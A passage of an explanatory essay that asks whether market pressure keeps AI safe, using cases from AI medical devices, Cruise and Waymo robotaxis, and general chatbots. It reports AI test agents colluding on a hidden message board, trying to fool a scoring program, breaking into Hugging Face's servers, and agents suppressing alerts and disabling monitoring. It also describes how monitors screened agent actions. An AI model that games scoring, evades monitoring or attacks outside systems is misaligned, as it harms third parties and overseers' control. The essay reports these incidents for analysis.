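Legislators could also make the provider pay for accidents. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the product firms to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass on the cost. This assumes that the provider and each firm can also bargain over the firm's safety work. Adding new liability usually increases investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

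The result about moving liability also assumes that the product firm can pay damages. If it can't, making a rich provider liable for the same harm adds an incentive for safety.

The EU has moved in this direction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that the recent Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive also allows joint and several liability, so when two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A provider that might have to pay for a bankrupt customer's failure has a reason to find out what that customer is building. The directive covers products in general, so it is compatible with the broad sense of "alone".

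## Find out whether there is a product for the market to judge

Every company in a supply chain has customers who can complain or leave. But a general-purpose model can do serious damage before anyone buys it, and some models are never sold.

### Harm before the first sale

The danger can begin in training. Developers now train many models by setting them tasks, letting them run programs on the company's computers, and reinforcing behaviour that scores well. A model that escapes the computer assigned to it may reach other people's computers. Testing carries a similar risk because testers ask for dangerous behaviour, such as breaking into a practice target, and may switch off safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. A thief who copies the finished model's weights can run it without safeguards.

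The laboratory's staff may also use the model long before its release, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. In April 2026, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, Anthropic was not planning to release its Mythos model to the public, although the model led on nearly every test the company reported.

Market pressure probably helps most against model theft, since a stolen model may end up with a competitor. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that hostile states might steal its secrets and that spies might apply for jobs under false names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But market pressure reflects only the developer's lost sales, not the harm criminals could do to others with the stolen model.

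Most narrow products are harmless before they go on sale. A program that reads X-rays can't hurt a patient until a doctor relies on it. Self-driving software is an exception because developers test it on public roads. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### Internal deployment at Anthropic

Some of the most detailed figures on internal deployment come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of this work in which Claude operated without human involvement.

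The 26 per cent is a share of Anthropic's research, not of Claude's total use, and the company derived it from its own records. But internal use is clearly large. About 30,000 agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Other software did nearly all the supervising of the agents. One system checked each action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions the agents made that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for further automated review, and people looked at roughly 50 of the most serious cases.

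Customers give Anthropic some reason to supervise these agents well, because faulty code may end up in a product. But customers can't react to a fault that never reaches them, or that reaches them years later in a form nobody can trace. Anthropic warned in its filing that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws "difficult to detect or remediate".

Even specialists have trouble judging this risk from outside. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic had written that February about the risks of automating its research. METR thought the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, because a survey of how people used the model was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before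 fully automating it. METR's criticism doesn't show that the risk was high, but an ordinary customer could not have made even this check.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. During the test, its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company that had no part in the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype "not intended for release". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to it.

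The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but those stuck on hard exercises found a way to leave each other messages. METR investigated with the research group Redwood Research, and its full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

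METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Many already had an answer that would have passed. They had read that the scorer would check how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and refused to help. Another noted that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

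OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages and reached the internet during training | One team noticed |
| 27 June | Used a message board to move around OpenAI's network | On-call staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared software service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service without grasping what the message board meant, and testing resumed |
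| 10–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Responded to an alert and traced the agents to Hugging Face |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is the source for the June alert, and it also reports that the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

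METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI limited the inquiry to certain dates and could remove confidential information. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

By OpenAI's own account, these test agents lacked some of the protections that the company builds into products for customers. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, the tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Testers leave some protections off because they need to know what a model can do without them. But software that only reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm could have run without spoiling the test. OpenAI said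 that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, so it would be too strong to say that laboratories protect only what they sell. That monitoring did not cover the tests, however. Customers could not have noticed this gap, so they could not have pressed OpenAI to close it.

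### The response to the break-in

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It also made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff must now pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company said these changes had come at significant cost and delayed its research.

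This is evidence that a laboratory may pay for safety before a court makes it. OpenAI's motives are harder to identify. It may have feared lawsuits or bad publicity, and many of its staff were presumably alarmed. The agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, so the company needed better security to protect itself. It might have made smaller changes if the test had harmed only outsiders.

There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI for the incident, which by the company's account affected neither their data nor their service. In Trout's terms it was a non-product accident, the kind against which market pressure is weakest. Anthropic would have been an obvious choice for customers leaving OpenAI in large numbers, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI between July and September. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per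 cent to $16.8 billion, which was slow growth by its standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to how customers rated the two companies' models.

One quarter's revenue can't rule out a small reaction from customers. Worried customers also had no obviously safer supplier, since Anthropic and Meta later admitted to similar incidents, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Investors' reactions are even harder to measure because OpenAI's shares were not trading on a stock exchange in July, so economists can't run the kind of event study they have used for recalls and pollution.

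The clearest outside response came from the government of California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He also said it was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself reported these as cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

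OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's more recent discovery that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes probably matter most, because it is hard to say what profit a company makes from testing a model it never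 sells. Both claims rest on laws that apply to businesses of every kind, so the suit is compatible with the broad sense of "alone" but not the strict one.

### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Some founders have seen having no customers as an advantage. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe system far more capable than people. In their announcement, they said this would leave their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". OpenAI's founders had a similar idea when they started it as a non-profit in 2015, wanting its research to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

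This argument reverses the claim about markets by treating commerce as the source of danger instead of the restraint. It has some merit, because a laboratory with no launch date or quarterly sales target can delay a risky experiment more easily than a rival with both. But the race models discussed earlier involve a single large prize for building the most powerful system first, and a laboratory can want that prize without selling anything along the way.

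A laboratory without products also has to find money elsewhere. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing than it expected to raise from donors. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept control but only about a quarter of the shares. By June 2026, OpenAI was expected to publish its own plans for a stock market listing within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

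Safe Superintelligence held out longer, raising about $3 billion by late 2025 with no product on sale. In an interview that November, though, Sutskever said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, and that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. A laboratory that sells nothing avoids the commercial pressure that comes with gradual release, but it also loses the chance to show the public what the technology can do and to learn from failures while they are still small.

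Such laboratories can escape regulation as easily as they escape the judgment of customers. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued that rules on AI applications would probably not reach basic research. A law on medical software, for example, applies once somebody offers a program to a hospital, and by then the research may be years old. They also argued that commerce would increasingly encourage such research, because general systems could make automation much cheaper.

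### Whether investors and staff can replace customers

A defender of the market can reply that even a laboratory with no product hopes to have customers one day and needs investors and staff now. The hope of future customers is a real incentive, but delay and uncertainty weaken it quickly. Suppose a scandal would cost a laboratory $10 billion in profit five years from now. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, a plausible figure for a risky start-up, that loss is worth about $4 billion today. If the laboratory has a one in ten chance of reaching the market, the expected loss is $400 million. If outsiders also have only a one in ten chance of learning what happened in a private test, the expected loss falls to $40 million.

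Investors can ask questions that customers can't, and a stock market listing forces a company to answer some of them in public. Of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, 93 describe risks. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that models might resist being shut down. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results.

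But the length of the warnings proves little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Doing so also protects them if shareholders later sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to anyone other than investors. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that securities law assumes the worst outcome of an investment is financial. A shareholder can lose only the price of the shares, even if the company causes a catastrophe.

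Investors do not seem to have been deterred. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value would probably exceed $1 trillion. By contrast, Mowshowitz reported that prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4 per cent on news of its slower growth. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a loss of $40 billion after a quarter in which revenue still grew by nearly half.

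Investors may penalise caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Axios predicted that its duty to develop AI responsibly could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Anthropic's founders have limited shareholders' influence by keeping a special class of share that, on Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. This protects them from investor pressure, whether investors want faster or more careful development.

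Staff are better placed than investors to check a company because they can see a model that nobody outside has used. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the resignation added to public anxiety about AI, and that several company leaders called for slower development in the following days. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies could pace themselves.

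The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had some influence, although the leaders had other reasons to speak, including the Hugging Face attack. But people can see a danger and still be unable to stop it. Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed its agents reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the work continued. The calls for a slowdown also did not commit anyone to act first. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing Anthropic made the following month, the company still makes any slowdown depend on its rivals.

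## Judge three systems from start to finish

If the usual claim is right, market pressure alone should constrain medical devices and robotaxis, which each do one job, but not general chatbots. All three have had well-documented safety failures, so we can check who found each problem, who made the company act, and how customers responded.

### Medical devices that use AI

Companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI medical devices in the United States. Most of the devices are narrow. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78 per cent of those on the market are for radiology, where a typical product marks suspicious areas on a scan. Hospitals and clinics buy the software, but a patient suffers most of the harm if it misses a tumour. The hospital bears some of the harm too, since it may lose a lawsuit and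 wants its patients to recover.

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and usually doesn't have to test it on patients first. The older device may have entered the market the same way, so a long chain of devices can rest on very little clinical evidence. The route also gives companies less commercial reason to test. A company that runs a proper trial launches later than a rival that skips it, and the rival may be able to cite the tested device as its own precedent.

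The trial would still be profitable if hospitals insisted on evidence, but often there is none for them to compare. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices at the time of authorisation. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women. Buyers are therefore unlikely to notice before they sign that a maker has skimped on testing, and concern for reputation can discourage skimping only if buyers might notice it.

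In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, which covered about 935,000 units.

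Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4 per cent) came within a year of authorisation, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recalls, while about 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year and about 8 per cent within five years. The comparison with other devices may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended in November 2024. Any recall by then of a device authorised in early 2024 would count as early.

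Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls and nearly 99 per cent of the recalled units. Among recalled devices, 97 per cent of those from smaller listed companies had no reported validation, compared with 40 per cent of those from private companies.

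Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing listed companies to launch quickly, in which case one part of market pressure would be making devices less safe. They call for further study, and there are more innocent explanations. A listed company probably sells more of each device, so more doctors could find its faults, and it may have more staff to report them. A start-up's device could have the same fault and not be recalled because hardly anyone uses it.

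The link with missing validation looks weaker in a later study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, many of which must also have been in the earlier sample. Companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Other differences between the devices explain part of this gap. After adjusting for them, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

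They also found that devices combining software with hardware had far more recalls (12.1 per cent) than software sold by itself (2.1 per cent). Problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly associated with a recall. The maker can't prevent all these problems alone, because they depend partly on how a hospital trains its staff.

Neither study measured whether hospitals cancelled contracts or share prices fell, so they don't show how hard the market punished a recall. The FDA let companies sell devices without clinical trials, and it kept the public records that made both studies possible. Companies had still not resolved 108 of the 182 recalls when the first study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, so any pressure from hospitals wasn't getting many faults repaired quickly.

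### The end of Cruise

Robotaxis are also narrow, although they act far more autonomously than software that reads scans. Cruise, a San Francisco company about 90 per cent owned by General Motors (GM), was the first to sell driverless rides in the city. Its cars could hurt anyone on the street, not just its paying passengers.

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

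Most of what a robotaxi does to avoid collisions protects both passengers and pedestrians. Staying still when somebody is under the car protects only that person, so passengers had little reason to ask about it before booking a ride.

Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with Cruise the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that it had moved again. The officials learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October they suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with no end date, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the company could still test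 cars with a safety driver.

Cruise and its critics disagree about whether it meant to deceive anyone. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm concluded that staff had not intentionally misled regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says the investigators blamed technical problems, poor judgement and "a failure of leadership". In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that both Cruise and GM were clients of the law firm, and argues that whatever happened with the regulators, Cruise at some point began deliberately misleading the public. Cruise decided not to correct its first statement about the crash, and its head of communications said it had no obligation to share anything with the press.

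Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, only after GM, an investor in Cruise, urged it to. Market pressure worked here as its defenders hope, though GM was improving a report to a regulator.

Passengers had no real chance to react. They couldn't object to the dragging while Cruise kept quiet about it, and after the suspension Cruise had no driverless service in California to boycott. Within days, Cruise grounded its cars in the rest of the country, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, and said it wanted to earn public trust. It later lost almost all of its senior executives and dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff.

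GM kept funding the robotaxis for more than a year. Then, on 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop, because expanding the business would take too much time and money and the market was becoming more competitive. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not give the crash as a reason in the announcement.

There is a good case that the market ended Cruise. GM had spent more than $10 billion on it, and a consultant told Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, that profits were still a long way off. Ford and Volkswagen had already backed away from their own robotaxis, though no regulator had suspended their permits. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* mentions reports that the victim settled for between $8 million and $12 million, less than 1 per cent of the $1.3 billion that Cruise cost GM in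 2024.

But GM had been willing to accept heavy losses as long as Cruise was growing. After its permit was suspended, Cruise spent 2024 trying to restart, with little revenue, while its main rival, Waymo, opened in new cities. GM might have given up eventually anyway, but the suspension probably hastened the end by making it much more expensive to wait. Officials, not customers or investors, took the cars off the road 22 days after the crash.

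### Waymo's record and recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has much better evidence of safety than most sellers of AI. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The first figure implies about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,025. There were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, who aren't Waymo's customers.

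Waymo chose the method and published the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. It also notes that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped beforehand. The data are weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare. Even if there had been no deaths in 270 million miles, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average for human drivers.

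A good average can hide particular faults, and Waymo has recalled its software six times since the start of May 2025. Waymo owns every car, so a recall usually means it updates the software or limits where the cars may drive, and files a public report.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | First known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit chains and gates | Waymo had updated every car by December 2024 |
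| December 2025 | 3,067 | Could drive on while a school bus was still stopped for children | Waymo's monitoring caught a case in September, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in October |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow down for a flooded road but not stop | Waymo restricted its cars the same day |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Could drive into freeway construction zones | Waymo limited freeway driving in April and again in May |
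| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo had already updated the response to hand signals |

In several cases Waymo acted before any regulator ordered it to. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into floodwater, and the same day Waymo stopped sending cars to similar roads in bad weather, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco on 18 May, the company restricted freeway driving the next day. It began to return to freeways on 25 June with new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). These restrictions cost Waymo fares, so they are evidence that it took real care, but not that customers caused it to. Waymo had seen what happened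 to Cruise, and a company that can lose its permit has a strong reason to act before officials do.

In the other recalls, the regulator was more active. Waymo had removed the fault with chains and gates from its whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but it didn't decide on a formal recall until May 2025. In between, it discussed the risk with federal officials and gave them details of nine more collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

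The school bus fault began when Waymo changed how its cars predict the movements of others. The cars were meant to avoid blocking buses. After the change, the software in some cars wrongly determined that the car was blocking a stopped school bus, so the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo found the first case itself, but media reports had prompted federal investigators to open an inquiry almost two weeks before Waymo decided to send out the fix.

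The problem continued after Waymo announced the fix, and schools in Austin reported five more incidents in November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The children leaving the bus bear this risk, though a passenger in a hurry may not mind.

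The freeway fix also fell short. On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger whose car sped up through a construction zone in May and who thought he was going to die. This danger did fall on customers, yet Waymo put its cars back on freeways with a fix that proved inadequate. The company, which reported no injuries or collisions in the latest freeway incidents, then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. It filed the two November recalls on the 19th. The next day it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving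 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Passengers have kept using Waymo throughout. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported in November 2025 that Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Between February and August 2026, it carried more than 100,000 people in Houston and nearly 150,000 in Dallas. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, someone who switched to an ordinary taxi would probably be in more danger. Staying with the service as a whole may therefore be sensible, but it puts hardly any pressure on the company to fix one fault around school buses.

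Permits also affect how much choice passengers have. A paper for the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state, so anyone who disliked its conduct could still call an Uber but could not easily have switched to a safer robotaxi. Officials in this industry can also create market pressure that customers would not have applied themselves. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that the freeway ban could change routes, the length of rides and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft, which makes the ban a commercial penalty as well.

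### The flattering chatbot

Among general chatbots, the best-documented failure is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

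Customer feedback was part of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main score gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery even though no user has asked for a less honest assistant.

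The same preference then got through the checks before release. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery, and its safety tests were mostly about malicious users. It relied on the favourable figures and released the new version despite those testers' unease.

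OpenAI later called this "the wrong call", though that is easier to see in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and says that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. Testers often sense something odd about a new model, and a company that stopped every time would release very little.

The correction was much quicker than any in the other two industries. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had led its staff to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. No regulator or court had told them to. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery in future and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the figures look good.

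Market pressure in the strict sense therefore helped cause this failure and then helped fix it. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer a few seconds after reading it, while the weekend's complaints reflected many conversations, which people could compare. The fault was also unusually easy to notice because the change was sudden and users remembered the old version. If the model had become a little more flattering with each of ten updates, its ratings might have risen every time without users noticing a change to complain about.

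### Children, scandals and switching

Other harms from chatbots stayed private until families went to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Both cases relied mainly on ordinary injury law, so they fall under the broad sense of "alone".

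Both companies then changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court had ordered these changes, and the companies may also have feared losing customers. But the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from both in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month.

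These teenagers used the products, so the harm fell on people within the market, but customers' choices still gave little warning of it. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night looks like a satisfied customer in the usage figures, and the parents who would have objected had not seen the conversations. The companies could afford to compensate individual families, but some insurers now exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies, which leaves smaller firms more exposed.

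Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a harder test because its failures were very public. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. About a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which X displayed publicly.

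As with other kinds of misuse, customers did the harm, mostly to people with no connection to xAI. X first limited image requests to paying users. It blocked edits that undress real people only after Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended access to Grok and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. The scandal doesn't seem to have driven many users away. Apptopia, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from about 14 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in January 2026. Grok also had a ready audience on X, so it might have grown even faster without the scandal.

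Users can leave over a company's conduct when an alternative is easy to install. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military just as Anthropic was losing its Pentagon contract for refusing unrestricted use of its model. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day, and downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 per cent. Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

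The 295 per cent rise in uninstalls was smaller than it sounds. If one user in 10,000 removes the app on a normal day, the rise means about four do, and ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users at the time. People who delete the app can also keep using the website. The users who deleted it were objecting to a military contract that had been in the headlines for days, not to a fault in the product.

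### The three systems compared

| | AI medical devices | Robotaxis | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Mostly narrow | Narrow, but highly autonomous | General-purpose model and product together |
| Who is harmed | Patients, more than the hospitals that buy | Passengers and other road users | Users, including children, and strangers through misuse |
| Can buyers tell? | Often not, as half had no reported clinical study | They can see the crash record but not most specific faults | They notice sudden faults but not slow or private harm |
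| Could the seller pay? | Large firms yes, start-ups perhaps not | Yes, for ordinary crashes | For individual injuries, but not for a catastrophe |
| What do rivals do? | Can launch sooner by skipping trials | Waymo expanded while Cruise was off the road | Compete to please users, who can switch easily |
| Who pays for safety? | The maker, with hospitals responsible for proper use | One company runs both software and cars | One company usually trains the model and sells the chatbot |
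| Is there a product to judge? | Yes | Yes, where officials allow it | Yes, but much testing and internal use is out of sight |
| What customers and investors did | No measured response to recalls | Passengers stayed with Waymo, and GM urged disclosure and later stopped funding Cruise | Feedback helped to cause and reverse the flattery, and some users left ChatGPT over a military contract |
| What regulators and courts did | Authorised devices without trials and published recalls | Suspended Cruise and barred Waymo from California's freeways | Lawsuits came before protections for children, and government action before the strictest limits on Grok |

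Whether a system was narrow or general-purpose predicted fairly well how hard it would be to test. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because everybody agrees on what a crash is. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus when it made the update. Generality also explains much of the trouble with Grok, since software that can edit any photograph can make a stranger appear undressed, which a program that reads X-rays cannot do.

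Classing the systems as narrow or general-purpose did not predict well who would correct a fault. The quickest correction made without a regulator was to the general-purpose system, because users met its flattery every day and the company could reverse it in a day. Both narrow systems depended heavily on government, even though the robotaxi companies were rich and watched their cars closely. In each industry, when customers did not complain, the people at risk were mostly those who had not chosen the product or could not judge it, such as a patient having a scan, a woman on a crossing or a child stepping off a school bus.

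## Choose what to add where market pressure fails

A remedy for one market failure may do nothing for another. Publishing a robotaxi company's crash record helps passengers choose between companies, but it protects a pedestrian only if passengers, courts or officials act on it. The remedy should therefore depend on which of the earlier questions had a bad answer.

| What has failed | What to add | How it works | Main objection |
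|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't see the danger | Disclosure rules and outside audits | Buyers notice poor care more often, so careful sellers can charge for it | Firms prepare for the known test, and no test covers every use of a general model |
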